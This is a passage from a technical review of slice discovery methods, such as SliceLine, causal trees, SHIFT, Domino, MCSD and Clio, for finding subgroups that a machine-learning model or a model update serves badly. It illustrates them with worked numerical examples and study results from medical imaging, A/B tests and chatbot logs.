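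For a monitor, the first three steps matter most because they can raise an alarm without any retraining. In the hair task, the ordinary model was 95.7% accurate overall and 59.1% accurate in its worst cluster. That gap is a clear warning, but accuracy in the worst actual subgroup was even lower, at 41.1%. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 90% of them, but they made up only 13% of its members. The rest were blond women, and the model's better results on them raised the cluster's average.

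GEORGE's results also depend on the choice of representation. With features from a separate, pretrained image model, its worst-subgroup accuracy on hair rose to 86.0%, as good as training with the true subgroup labels. The same change made the results worse on birds, and a monitor without subgroup labels would have had difficulty knowing which representation to trust.

These results are six years old, and newer slice discovery algorithms search in other ways, but one objection to GEORGE also applies to many of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Metadata* that clusters can reveal uneven performance without showing clinicians what failed or why. Their method estimates familiar attributes from each image, such as the patient's age group or the image quality, and compares results by attribute. This makes the groups easier to describe, but the method can find only differences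 linked to attributes that someone chose to estimate.

### Newer evidence from X-rays and skin lesions

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested whether clustering images reveals larger accuracy gaps than grouping them by recorded attributes such as age and sex. They clustered the images using the predictions of the model under test and features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model. They formed the clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another.

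In one test, researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays so that both were misleading clues to the diagnosis. Analysing the results by one mark missed the larger gaps caused by the other, but clustering revealed those gaps without information about either mark. On unaltered X-rays, clustering repeatedly found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while splitting the images by any recorded attribute found none. On skin lesions, it found a group of 738 images with 5% accuracy.

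A later, larger study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), divided chest X-rays into 15 groups and tested a model for detecting an enlarged heart. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded attributes. The table shows four of the 15 groups.

| What set the group apart | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity (share of healthy hearts correctly cleared) |
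|---|---|---|---|
| All test X-rays, for comparison | 87% | 47% | 94% |
| The model's own positive predictions | 61% | 98% | 2% |
| High body-mass index, male | 89% | 10% | 95% |
| Pacemakers, positive predictions and other traits | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| Nothing in the records | 88% | 22% | 96% |

In the group with many heavier men, the model was more accurate than it was across all patients, but it missed about nine in ten of the enlarged hearts.

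The lowest accuracy is weaker evidence of a harmed subgroup than it seems, because a search that uses predictions can gather false alarms into one group without finding a kind of patient for whom the model works badly. If a group consists almost entirely of X-rays that the model called positive, its sensitivity will be close to 100% and its specificity close to zero, however good the model is. The 61% is mostly the share of those positive predictions that were right. Something similar probably happened with the skin lesions. Only 17 of the 738 were malignant, so at 5% accuracy the model must have called at least 684 harmless lesions malignant.

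Many groups also remained partly or wholly unexplained, even though the dataset has more than 80 recorded attributes. Two groups with similar profiles differed by 6 points in accuracy. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the gaps were about as large, but the groups were different and more strongly linked to lung disease. Even when a group is unexplained, a hospital can send its members to a specialist while someone investigates.

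The researchers tried retraining the model to do better on the group with many pacemakers. Among pacemaker cases, the average of its accuracies on enlarged and normal hearts rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The test used only 200 annotated images, so a gain that small could easily be chance.

None of these studies compared an old version of a model with a new one, so they identify groups that a model serves badly rather than groups that an update harmed. A monitor could also use clusters to compare versions, but should form them once, with the old version or a separate model, so that cases do not move between groups.

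### Best on average, worst for up to 75%?

In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as saying that the model that performs best on average could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" in a new setting. The underlying paper is *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues. The meaning of this range depends on how they selected the data.

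1. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset on data from one setting, such as a group of hospitals, and measured each model's accuracy there.
2. They ran the models on data from another setting and recorded which examples each model got right.
3. They searched for a subset of the new examples on which models with higher accuracy in the first setting tended to have lower accuracy.
4. They repeated the search for different subset sizes and reported the largest subset in which this reverse relationship was strong enough, with a correlation of about −0.3 or below.

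The 6% figure comes from a dataset of drawings and photographs, and the 75% figure from chest X-rays. Five other tests gave results between 25% and 50%. These are the largest subsets that a deliberate search could find, so they do not estimate the share of patients harmed at a typical hospital. The negative correlation means that models that did better overall tended to do worse on the subset, but the best model overall was not necessarily the worst there.

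A search for subgroups can find one that contains most of the data and reverses the overall result. Suppose that, of 1,000 X-rays, two models both get 700 right, only model A gets 150 right, only model B gets 100 right, and both get 50 wrong. Model A wins by 850 to 800. But if someone removes 51 of the X-rays that only A got right, B wins by 800 to 799 on the remaining 949. Model A is now "worse on 95% of the data", although those X-rays may have nothing in common except the way someone chose them.

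Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset using some of the models and tested it on others, and the reverse relationship persisted. For chest X-rays, it was weaker but still present when the two sets of models had different kinds of architecture. Random subsets showed no such reversal, and subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong rarely did. This is good evidence that many models share the same misleading shortcuts. However, the reversal did not appear in general-purpose vision-language models, which the researchers had not trained on either setting.

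Identifying whom the shortcuts harm is harder. In the chest X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a certain group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the full set, so these conditions describe the subset only loosely. The researchers also used AI models to describe the photograph subsets in words, but the results were inconsistent. The search returns a list of specific images, and a hospital cannot tell from that list whether its next patient belongs to the group.

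## Searching recorded attributes for groups an update made worse

A search that uses only recorded attributes returns groups with descriptions, such as "new users on phones", so a monitor can look up the same groups in the next update's data. The search is difficult because there are so many possible groups.

With 20 yes-or-no attributes, 40 slices are defined by one attribute and 760 by two (190 pairs of attributes, with four combinations each). Slices defined by three attributes add another 9,120, and allowing any number of attributes gives about 3.5 billion in total. Many of these slices are empty or tiny, but plenty are not. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) counted 192,099 slices that each held at least 1% of the people in census data with 14 attributes.

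### Slice Finder and SliceLine

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool called Slice Finder that starts with broad slices of the data and narrows them.

1. Divide numerical attributes such as age into ranges, and list every slice defined by one attribute.
2. Compare the model's average loss in each slice with its average loss on all other cases. Keep the slice as a candidate if the difference is large relative to how much losses vary from case to case.
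3. Test whether chance could explain the difference, with a correction for the number of slices tested.
4. Report the slices that pass. Add another attribute to those that fail, and repeat until there are enough slices to report.

One test of Slice Finder used a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The largest problem group, or slice, was the 14,065 married people out of about 30,000 people in total. Slice Finder reports such a slice without dividing it further, which keeps the descriptions short. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) object in *SliceLine* that this can hide a smaller group within the slice that has much worse errors.

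Their tool gives every slice a score that trades error against size:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{n_S} - 1\right).$$

Here $\bar e_S$ is the average error in the slice, $\bar e$ is the average error overall, and the slice contains $n_S$ of the $n$ cases. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much error counts relative to size. With 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases and $\alpha$ at 0.95, the value in most of the SliceLine tests, a slice of 1,000 cases with a 30% error rate scores 1.45. A slice of 200 cases with the same error rate scores −0.55, so SliceLine doesn't report it, because it reports only slices with positive scores. A monitor looking for small groups therefore needs a higher $\alpha$. At 0.99, the smaller slice scores 1.49.

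SliceLine saves time by skipping slices that cannot score well. Adding a requirement to a slice can only remove cases, so no part of a slice can contain more cases or more errors than the whole. By default, SliceLine ignores slices with less than 1% of the data or fewer than 32 cases, so the minimum here is 100 cases. If a slice has 400 cases and 60 errors, the highest-scoring group it could contain would have 100 cases and all 60 errors. At $\alpha$ = 0.95 that group would score −0.2, so SliceLine can skip everything inside the slice.

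On an advertising dataset with 192 million rows, only 209 of 75.6 million attribute values were common enough to consider. Searching combinations of up to six attributes took 42 minutes on a small computer cluster. The shortcut works less well when attributes overlap heavily, and for several other datasets Sagadeeva and Boehm stopped at three or four attributes.

### Subset scanning

*Subset scanning* can return several values of one attribute as a single group. This would help with an example in *Concise Summarization of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Using Total Variation Regularized Regression* (2016), in which a change benefits users of every browser except several old versions of Internet Explorer. Slice Finder's main search and SliceLine would treat each old version as a separate slice, and each might be too small to report.

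This freedom makes the search much larger. Four attributes with five values each allow 31⁴ groups, or nearly a million. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, avoid checking them all. Their method finds the highest-scoring set of values for one attribute while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next attribute, and continues until the score stops rising. This can end at a group that scores higher than its neighbours but not the highest overall, so the software repeats the search from several random starting points, as *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) explains.

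The score measures how much better the group's outcomes fit if the model's predicted odds are wrong by a common factor $q$ than if they are right:

$$\text{score}(S) = \max_q \left[\log q \sum_{i \in S} y_i - \sum_{i \in S} \log(1 - p_i + q\,p_i)\right].$$

For person $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of an event, and $y_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. The score grows with the size of the error and the number of people, so a subset scan can find a modest error shared by many related small groups. In simulations of such errors, Zhang and Neill's method detected them about 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for a regression that treated each combination of attributes separately.

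They also tested COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. After correcting for the number of earlier offences, they found predictions were too high for women whose original offence was a misdemeanour and whose risk scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. Among these 202 women, the predicted reoffending rate was 38% and the actual rate was 21%. When a search combines values freely, as it did with these scores, the resulting group can be hard to explain or act on.

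*Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) describes subset scanning as a comparison of outcomes with expectations. The expectations need not come from the model under test, so a monitor looking for harm from an update could compare the new version's results on each kind of request with the old version's success rate.

### High error is not the same as new harm

Slice Finder and SliceLine normally search for slices where one version of a model has a high error rate. An update may not have caused those errors. The table shows invented results for a coding assistant.

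| Requests | Share | Old error rate | New error rate | Change (points) | SliceLine score on new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare programming languages | 5% | 40% | 38% | −2 | 1.29 |
| Very old codebases | 10% | 25% | 24% | −1 | 0.62 |
| Database queries | 5% | 4% | 12% | +8 | −0.89 |
| Everything else | 80% | 10% | 8% | −2 | −0.29 |
| Total | 100% | 12.7% | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0 |

A search for groups with high error rates finds rare languages, which the update improved. It misses database queries, where errors tripled, because their new error rate is close to the average. An operator who withdrew the update to help with rare languages would make results for them slightly worse.

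Chung and colleagues suggest a simple way to search for changes in performance instead, which is to run the same cases through the old and new models and search on the new model's loss minus the old model's. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI*, a survey by Godfrey, Golab and colleagues (2025), lists only a few tools that compare models in this way.

This substitution breaks SliceLine's shortcut, which assumes that errors are never negative. If half the cases in a slice improve and half get worse, the total change can be zero, and the software could skip the slice and miss the half that was badly harmed. Counting only negative flips (right before, wrong now) makes the shortcut valid again. A monitor would then have to check each reported slice for cases that changed from wrong to right, because a slice with many negative flips may still have improved overall.

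Giobergia and colleagues propose DriftInspector, which compares the accuracy of every slice above a minimum size in an earlier and a later period and raises an alarm if any difference is large relative to the noise. They tested it by reversing some of the correct answers for a randomly chosen subgroup in the census data. DriftInspector missed 14.6% of these changes and had a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. Most of the methods that tracked only overall accuracy missed between 25% and 46%. DriftInspector's advantage came from subgroups smaller than 10% of the data. For larger ones, tracking overall accuracy worked nearly as well.

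DriftInspector's output still needs interpretation, because a long list of alarms may come from a single problem. In a test on photographs of faces, the subgroup that the researchers had altered ranked 17th, and many of the slices above it were narrower versions of the same group. DriftInspector also compares time periods, so on its own it cannot separate the effect of an update from a change in the world. Comparing the old and new versions in an A/B test instead would solve this.

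### Causal trees and forests

A *causal tree* searches an A/B test's results for groups that the update affected differently. In *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Athey and Imbens (2015) proposed building it as follows.

1. Divide the users at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, try each way of splitting users by one attribute, and choose the split that best separates users with different effects.
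3. Split the resulting groups in the same way until further detail no longer justifies the extra noise.
4. Keep the groups, discard the first half's estimates, and estimate the effect in each group from the second half.

*Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* (2020) gives a simple version of the rule in step 2, which is to choose the split with the largest average squared effect. Suppose an update raises success by 1 point overall. If the effect is also 1 point on both phones and computers, splitting users into equal halves by device gives an average square of 1. If the update raises success by 5 points for one language group and lowers it by 3 for another of equal size, splitting by language gives (25 + 9) / 2 = 17. The tree therefore splits by language, which reveals the 3-point loss.

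Athey and Imbens use the term *honest* estimation for finding slices in one half of the data and estimating their effects in the other. Separate halves are needed because the search tends to pick slices that look extreme by luck. Suppose an update has no effect on any of 20 slices, and each slice's effect is measured with a standard error of 2 points. The worst slice will appear to lose about 3.7 points on average, but in fresh data the same slice will show an average loss of zero. However, estimating from half the users makes the margins of error about 41% wider.

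A *causal forest* combines many trees to estimate an effect for each user. This can capture finer differences, but a monitor then has to work out what the users with negative estimates have in common. Even an honest tree estimates only group averages reliably. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning and Its Implications* (2022) proves that, for some kinds of user, estimates from shallow honest trees can fail to converge to the true effect, however much data there is.

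*Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (Tu, Basu and colleagues, 2019) describes how LinkedIn used a causal tree to limit daily notifications. The company gave a small sample of members randomly chosen limits for two weeks, and the tree grouped members by how the limits affected their visits. The team chose a tree over a forest because responses were noisy and the tree-based method could do better in very noisy simulations. LinkedIn then set a different limit for each group. An operator that finds a harmed group could similarly keep the old version for that group, although maintaining several versions is more work than fixing one.

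### Uneven effects at Snap

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, has users in more than 200 countries and has searched many of its A/B tests for groups with unusual effects. Xie, Chen and Shi (2018), in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a method simpler than a causal tree. It gives each user a number whose average equals the effect of the change. When half of users get the new version, the number is twice the user's result for those who got it and minus twice the result for those who did not. The method then tests whether each country's average differs from the overall average, correcting for the number of countries.

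One experiment with a new layout had much worse effects in English-speaking countries than elsewhere. The team then realised that the layout favoured content in other languages and suppressed good content in English. In another experiment, a decline came from the people who viewed the most snaps (short photo or video messages). This led engineers to a fault in how the app loaded large numbers of snaps. A search over 24 million users and 20 attributes took less than an hour on a laptop.

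These searches compare each group's effect with the average, so a country can stand out because it gained less than others. To find harm, a monitor has to test whether the group's effect is below zero. Xie and colleagues had a related problem when they tried comparing the whole distribution of users' numbers in each group with the distribution for everyone. This flagged one group because more of its numbers were zero, even though its average effect did not differ detectably from the rest.

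In a later Snap paper, *A Systematic Paradigm for Detecting, Surfacing, and Characterizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (HTE)*, Cai and Wang (2022) recommend adding an initial test of whether effects vary between users at all. Without that test, they write, experimenters waste time looking for differences that do not exist.

### SHIFT: who got worse, and why

A slice's results can also fall because the users or the world changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents SHIFT, a method that searches for both the slice and the cause. It compares one model's performance in two settings, such as two hospitals or two periods. The analyst first chooses the minimum subgroup size to consider and the largest decline to tolerate.

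The first stage asks whether any subgroup above that size has declined by more than the tolerance, and runs a separate test for each of two causes. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change: a hospital might start treating more patients with several illnesses. In an *outcome shift*, the same inputs lead to different outcomes: similar patients might return to hospital more often because home care has got worse. To separate the two within a subgroup, let $L_{ab}$ be the average loss when the inputs are as common as in setting $a$ and lead to outcomes as they do in setting $b$. The rise in loss from setting 1 to setting 2 is then

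$$L_{22} - L_{11} = (L_{21} - L_{11}) + (L_{22} - L_{21}).$$

The first bracket is the part due to the covariate shift, and the second is the part due to the outcome shift. This is the earlier split between a mix effect and a within-slice effect, applied inside a subgroup.

As with an honest tree, one part of the data is used to choose the subgroup and the rest to test it. To look for an outcome shift, for example, machine-learning models estimate each person's expected loss in both settings and select the people whose expected loss rose by more than the tolerance. Software then summarises the selected people in short rules.

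If the first stage finds a decline, the second tests each candidate input, such as the patient's age, to see whether a shift in that input alone would explain the decline in every subgroup. SHIFT keeps the candidates that the data do not rule out. With little data, it may keep several wrong ones, so a person still has to investigate.

In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, the researchers changed either outcomes or inputs in one subgroup. SHIFT detected the change in outcomes 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests for changes in data. It detected the change in inputs 94% of the time, compared with 0% and 46%. In two further simulations, SHIFT's second stage identified the one input responsible and did not flag changes too small to matter.

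The researchers also tried SHIFT on two real datasets.

| | Health insurance coverage | Unplanned return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| First setting | Nebraska, 3,166 people | Academic hospital, 7,468 cases |
| Second setting | Louisiana, 12,000 people | Hospital serving poorer patients, 6,515 cases |
| Fall in accuracy overall | 13.7% | 6.1% |
| Fall in a subgroup SHIFT found | 19.4% | 15.4% |
| Subgroup's share of the second setting | 50.6% | 41.8% |

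In the hospital case, the second stage pointed to the number of emergency department visits as a cause of both kinds of shift. The researchers found that visits had been counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the count, the covariate shift no longer caused a detectable decline in any subgroup, so retraining the model would have been the wrong first response to this part of the problem.

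In the insurance case, SHIFT pointed to demographic attributes, which the researchers used to design the limited update described earlier. The limited update raised the AUC in Louisiana from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining for everyone. In the subgroup harmed by retraining for everyone, the AUC was 0.418 after that retraining and 0.664 after the limited update. These two subgroup figures had wide, overlapping confidence intervals (0.25–0.59 and 0.47–0.84), so the size of the harm is very uncertain.

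SHIFT can help explain why a slice's score fell between March and April. Running it on a frozen version of the model would show whether the slice itself had become harder. A monitor who can run the same cases through the model before and after an update does not need SHIFT to decide whether the update caused a loss, because the cases and their correct answers are identical.

### When attribute search fails

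The harmed slice may be too small for the search to include. SliceLine and DriftInspector normally ignore slices below 1% of the data, and the SHIFT simulations used a minimum of 5%. These minimums would exclude a group such as the 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A monitor can lower the minimum, but this adds many slices, each with little data. For some datasets, lowering the minimum made SliceLine more than ten times slower.

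The harmed group may also not be a simple combination of attributes. In the earlier example with phones, computers and two languages, every single-attribute slice gained 1 point while two of the four combinations lost 9. A causal tree chooses one split at a time and would have no basis for the first one, because both sides gained the same amount. Slice Finder, if used to search for changes in results, could find the loss because it keeps dividing slices that look harmless. Neither tool is likely to describe people whose rent exceeds a third of their income, even if the data record both amounts, because the group depends on a ratio and the tools divide each attribute separately.

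This kind of search cannot identify an attribute that nobody recorded. At best, it finds a recorded slice that overlaps with the harmed group, and the slice's other members dilute the loss, just as wrong guesses about membership do. Missing attributes are a particular problem for chatbots, because an account record may contain a user's country and device but not whether they are asking about a medicine or are in distress. Godfrey and colleagues list the choice of attributes for slicing language models as an open problem.

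## Finding harmed groups in text, images and conversation logs

Conversations often contain details that account records leave out. Most methods for searching text or images begin with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model calculates from each input. Inputs with similar content get similar lists, so software can group inputs by comparing their lists, without anyone labelling them first.

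### Domino: clustering by content and error

GEORGE clusters cases by their content, then checks which clusters have high error rates. Domino, a method from 2022, also uses the errors to form the clusters. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues describe its three steps in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*.

1. Calculate an embedding for each image with CLIP, which can also embed text. A photograph of a racing car gets numbers close to those for the phrase "a photo of a racing car".
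2. Fit a *mixture model*, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions.
3. Generate many phrases from templates such as "a photo of [blank]", and describe each slice with the phrases whose embeddings match it best.

If image $i$ has embedding $z_i$, correct label $y_i$ and prediction $\hat y_i$, step 2 chooses the clusters that maximise

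$$\sum_i \log \sum_k \pi_k \, P(z_i \mid k)\, P(y_i \mid k)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid k)^{\gamma},$$

where $\pi_k$ is cluster $k$'s share of the data. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to content. At zero, the clusters ignore errors. If $\gamma$ is very large, all the missed cars end up together, whatever the photographs show.

In one example, a standard image model made 155 errors when detecting cars in 50,000 photographs. Domino's slices included car interiors, racing cars and police vehicles, along with one slice whose images seemed to have nothing in common.

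To measure how often Domino misses a slice, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained thousands of models with known weaknesses. For one model, they selected celebrity photographs in which neckties and glasses usually went together, then trained it to detect neckties. The model correctly classified 99.1% of all people without a necktie, but only 51.9% of those who wore glasses. Domino found this slice without being told about the glasses.

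Across the whole benchmark, Domino did better than earlier methods but still missed more than 60% of the coherent slices. Embeddings that cover both images and text beat the tested model's own internal representation by 15 percentage points.

### Searching for error and coherence together

Clustering makes slices coherent only indirectly. Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a method called MCSD that includes coherence in the quantity it maximises. It first links each case to the cases with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. It then gives each case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen to maximise

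$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on case $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if case $j$ is one of case $i$'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The weights cannot add up to more than a share of the data that the analyst sets. The cases with the highest weights form the slice.

Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. A set of 100 unrelated errors scores 100. A set of 100 similar cases, 60 of them errors, scores 60 plus $\lambda$ times the number of neighbour links inside the set. If each case has five neighbours in the set and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the similar cases score 60 + 0.1 × 500 = 110, so MCSD selects them over the unrelated errors. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the similar cases score 85 and MCSD selects the unrelated errors.

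Yu and colleagues compared the two methods on 886 test settings from the Domino benchmark. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked cases in a reported slice belonged to the slice the researchers had planted.

| Planted weakness | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading link, as between neckties and glasses | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Too few examples of a subgroup | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels for a subgroup | 51.7% | 60.6% |

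The researchers also tested MCSD on text, using a model that detects toxic comments. The model recognised 61.2% of toxic comments overall, but only 25.2% of those in the slice MCSD found. ChatGPT compared ten comments from the slice with ten ordinary toxic ones, and the researchers checked its description. Most comments in the slice expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups, which the model had apparently learned to associate with harmless comments. Ten comments are a small sample for describing the slice, but the drop in accuracy is large.

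MCSD would suit a monitor because it needs only one number for each case, whereas Domino needs a correct label and a prediction, which open-ended chatbot answers lack. A monitor could replace the loss in MCSD with the new version's loss minus the old version's, though Yu and colleagues did not test this.

### Naming concepts before measuring errors

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) separates methods that form slices and then describe them, like Domino, from methods that describe every case first. The second approach avoids a common problem with clusters. An embedding mixes many properties, so a cluster may have no simple description, and software may give it a nonsensical one such as "a photo of setup by banana".

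HiBug2 uses a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image. The model then tags every image, and software checks combinations of tags that have at least ten images. This turns unlabelled images into a table that software can search much as SliceLine searches recorded attributes.

The search returns far more slices than anyone can investigate. Chen and colleagues counted a slice as a problem if the model performed 20 points below its overall level on it. Using combinations of three attributes, they found 1,086 such slices for a model that distinguishes five kinds of bear, and 11,357 for one that locates people's limbs.

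Some of these low scores are probably noise. If a model is 80% accurate on every kind of image, a slice of ten images will score 60% or less about 12% of the time. One wrongly tagged image can also change the average of a ten-image slice by 10 percentage points, although Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags would not change a slice's average.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's errors to suggest names for the harmed groups. For each class, the method takes the average embedding of the images the model got right and subtracts the average embedding of those it got wrong. It then retrieves the sentences from captions or medical reports that best match the difference. A language model reads these sentences and suggests a feature that the first set of images shares and the second lacks. The method then measures the error rate on images without that feature.

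For collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had needed a radiologist to notice the same shortcut. The language model processes only text, and using it cost about $28 in total. LADDER can miss a harmed group if no sentence in the collection describes what distinguishes it.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, May 2026) works only with models that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then choose an answer using only those predictions. For the cases the model got wrong, the method changes the predicted concepts one at a time to find which ones most influence the answers. It then clusters those cases by their predictions for the influential concepts.

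In one test of CB-SLICE, a model added two handwritten digits. One cluster showed that the model was reading a 3 on the right as a 2, a fault the researchers had not planted. In most tests, CB-SLICE also matched planted slices better than Domino, GEORGE and HiBug2 did. But it needs thorough concept labels and a model built around them, so it would not work directly on an ordinary chatbot.

### Why a coherent cluster can mislead

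A description can fit every case in a cluster even though the model may not do badly on the group it describes. To test how often this happens, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs of objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. Each set came from Domino, from another slice discovery method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of a model's errors. For each set, the participants described a group of photographs on which they thought the model did badly.

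The researchers then gathered new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 points below its accuracy for that kind of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| What participants saw | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
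| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino slices | 73% | 12.9 |

The only statistically significant difference in the share of correct descriptions was between Domino and random errors. Domino seems to help, but about a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were still wrong.

The number of photographs that fitted a description barely predicted whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms search for errors and can return an unrepresentative part of a group.

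Suppose a model misses 30% of stop signs, whether or not there is snow. Among 200 snowy photographs, it misses the sign in 60. A search for errors could return 18 of those 60, along with two snowy photographs that the model got right. Based on these 20 photographs, the model appears to be 10% accurate in snow, but its actual accuracy is 70%, the same as without snow.

People also described the same slice differently. Three participants looked at each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For 30% of slices, they gave three different descriptions. So it is worth asking several people to name a cluster and checking each name separately.

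### Failures in language models

If a monitor has already noticed a few related failures, a person can help software find more of them. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, using comments from a toxicity dataset. Their method trains a small classifier to recognise members of a slice from a language model's internal representation of each comment. A person then labels the comments whose classification is least certain, and the method retrains the classifier on those labels and repeats the process.

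For a slice based on readers marking that they disagreed with a comment, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. But if the slice contained only 15% of the comments, a classifier that excluded every comment would be almost as accurate, at 85%.

Slices about women or Christians needed only a few hundred labels, probably because the texts in them share vocabulary. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as disagreement or sadness, were harder to recognise. People had defined all the slices in advance, so the study tested how well the method recognises known groups rather than whether it can find unknown ones.

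ProbeLLM creates new test questions instead of relying on existing ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a search that switches between trying new topics and making small changes to questions it has already tried. To choose which earlier question $v$ to build on, it calculates

$$\text{priority}(v) = \hat p(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

Here $\hat p(v)$ is the share of questions built on $v$ that the model got wrong, $N(v)$ is the number of questions built on $v$, and $N(u)$ is the same count for the question $v$ was built on. Suppose $N(u)$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 1. If the model got five of the ten questions built on $v$ wrong, $v$ has a priority of 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05. A question with two questions built on it, both answered correctly, has a priority of 1.22, so the search tries it next. The formula stops the search from using its whole budget on the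 first weakness it finds.

After the search, ProbeLLM embeds each failed question together with a description of the mistake, then clusters the failures. Embedding the question alone would mostly group failures by topic, even if the model made different kinds of mistakes. To name a cluster, ProbeLLM shows a language model typical failures from the cluster's centre and failures from its edge, pairing the edge failures with the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The correct answers help keep the name from being too broad.

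The search found 19 clusters of failures in a small Llama model, compared with four from existing benchmarks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found 11, compared with two. Each question that exposed an error cost less than $0.10 to produce. However, about a third to a half of the failures did not fit any cluster, and the method works only for questions with a known answer.

ProbeLLM looks for hard questions, so its error rates do not measure how often users meet a problem. Huang and colleagues also compared failures across generations of GPT and Mistral models and found that they were concentrated in fewer, more specialised clusters in later generations. To attribute a cluster to an update, a monitor would have to run both the old and new versions on every generated question, because two separate searches could find different failures just by trying different questions.

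In a human evaluation, Huang and colleagues found that the clusters were coherent and useful for diagnosis. This evaluation is more recent than the study by Johnson and colleagues, but the two tested different things. People can find a cluster coherent even if the model does no worse on new cases that fit the cluster's name.

### Clio: clustering private conversations

The methods so far assume that someone is allowed to read the cases. Staff at a chatbot company should not read millions of private conversations, and there are too many for them to read anyway. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude. Sharma and colleagues later used this system to look for disempowerment.

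1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. Software embeds the answers and groups similar ones into a number of clusters that the analyst chooses, often thousands.
3. A language model writes a title and summary for each cluster from a sample of the answers.
4. Software discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a language model removes any whose summaries reveal private information.
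5. A language model organises the remaining clusters into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it put 94% of them into the right broad categories. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

The question in step 1 determines what Clio can find. If the question is about the task, Clio will probably put a distressed person who wants help with an email in the same group as everyone else who wants that help. To find distressed users, a monitor would have to ask about the user's emotional state, which requires already suspecting that it matters.

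The minimum cluster size can hide small groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy attacks on Clio, gives the example of removing clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a group that produced 0.15% of them would account for 150. If these were split evenly among four separate clusters, each would have about 38, and Clio would remove all four. If they joined larger clusters, the titles of those clusters might not mention the group.

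When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it does not apply these size limits or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Outside researchers who see only the published clusters therefore have a much weaker tool than the company's own safety team.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove a pattern is absent and is not useful for finding very rare behaviour. It also analyses only conversations, so it cannot show what users did afterwards.

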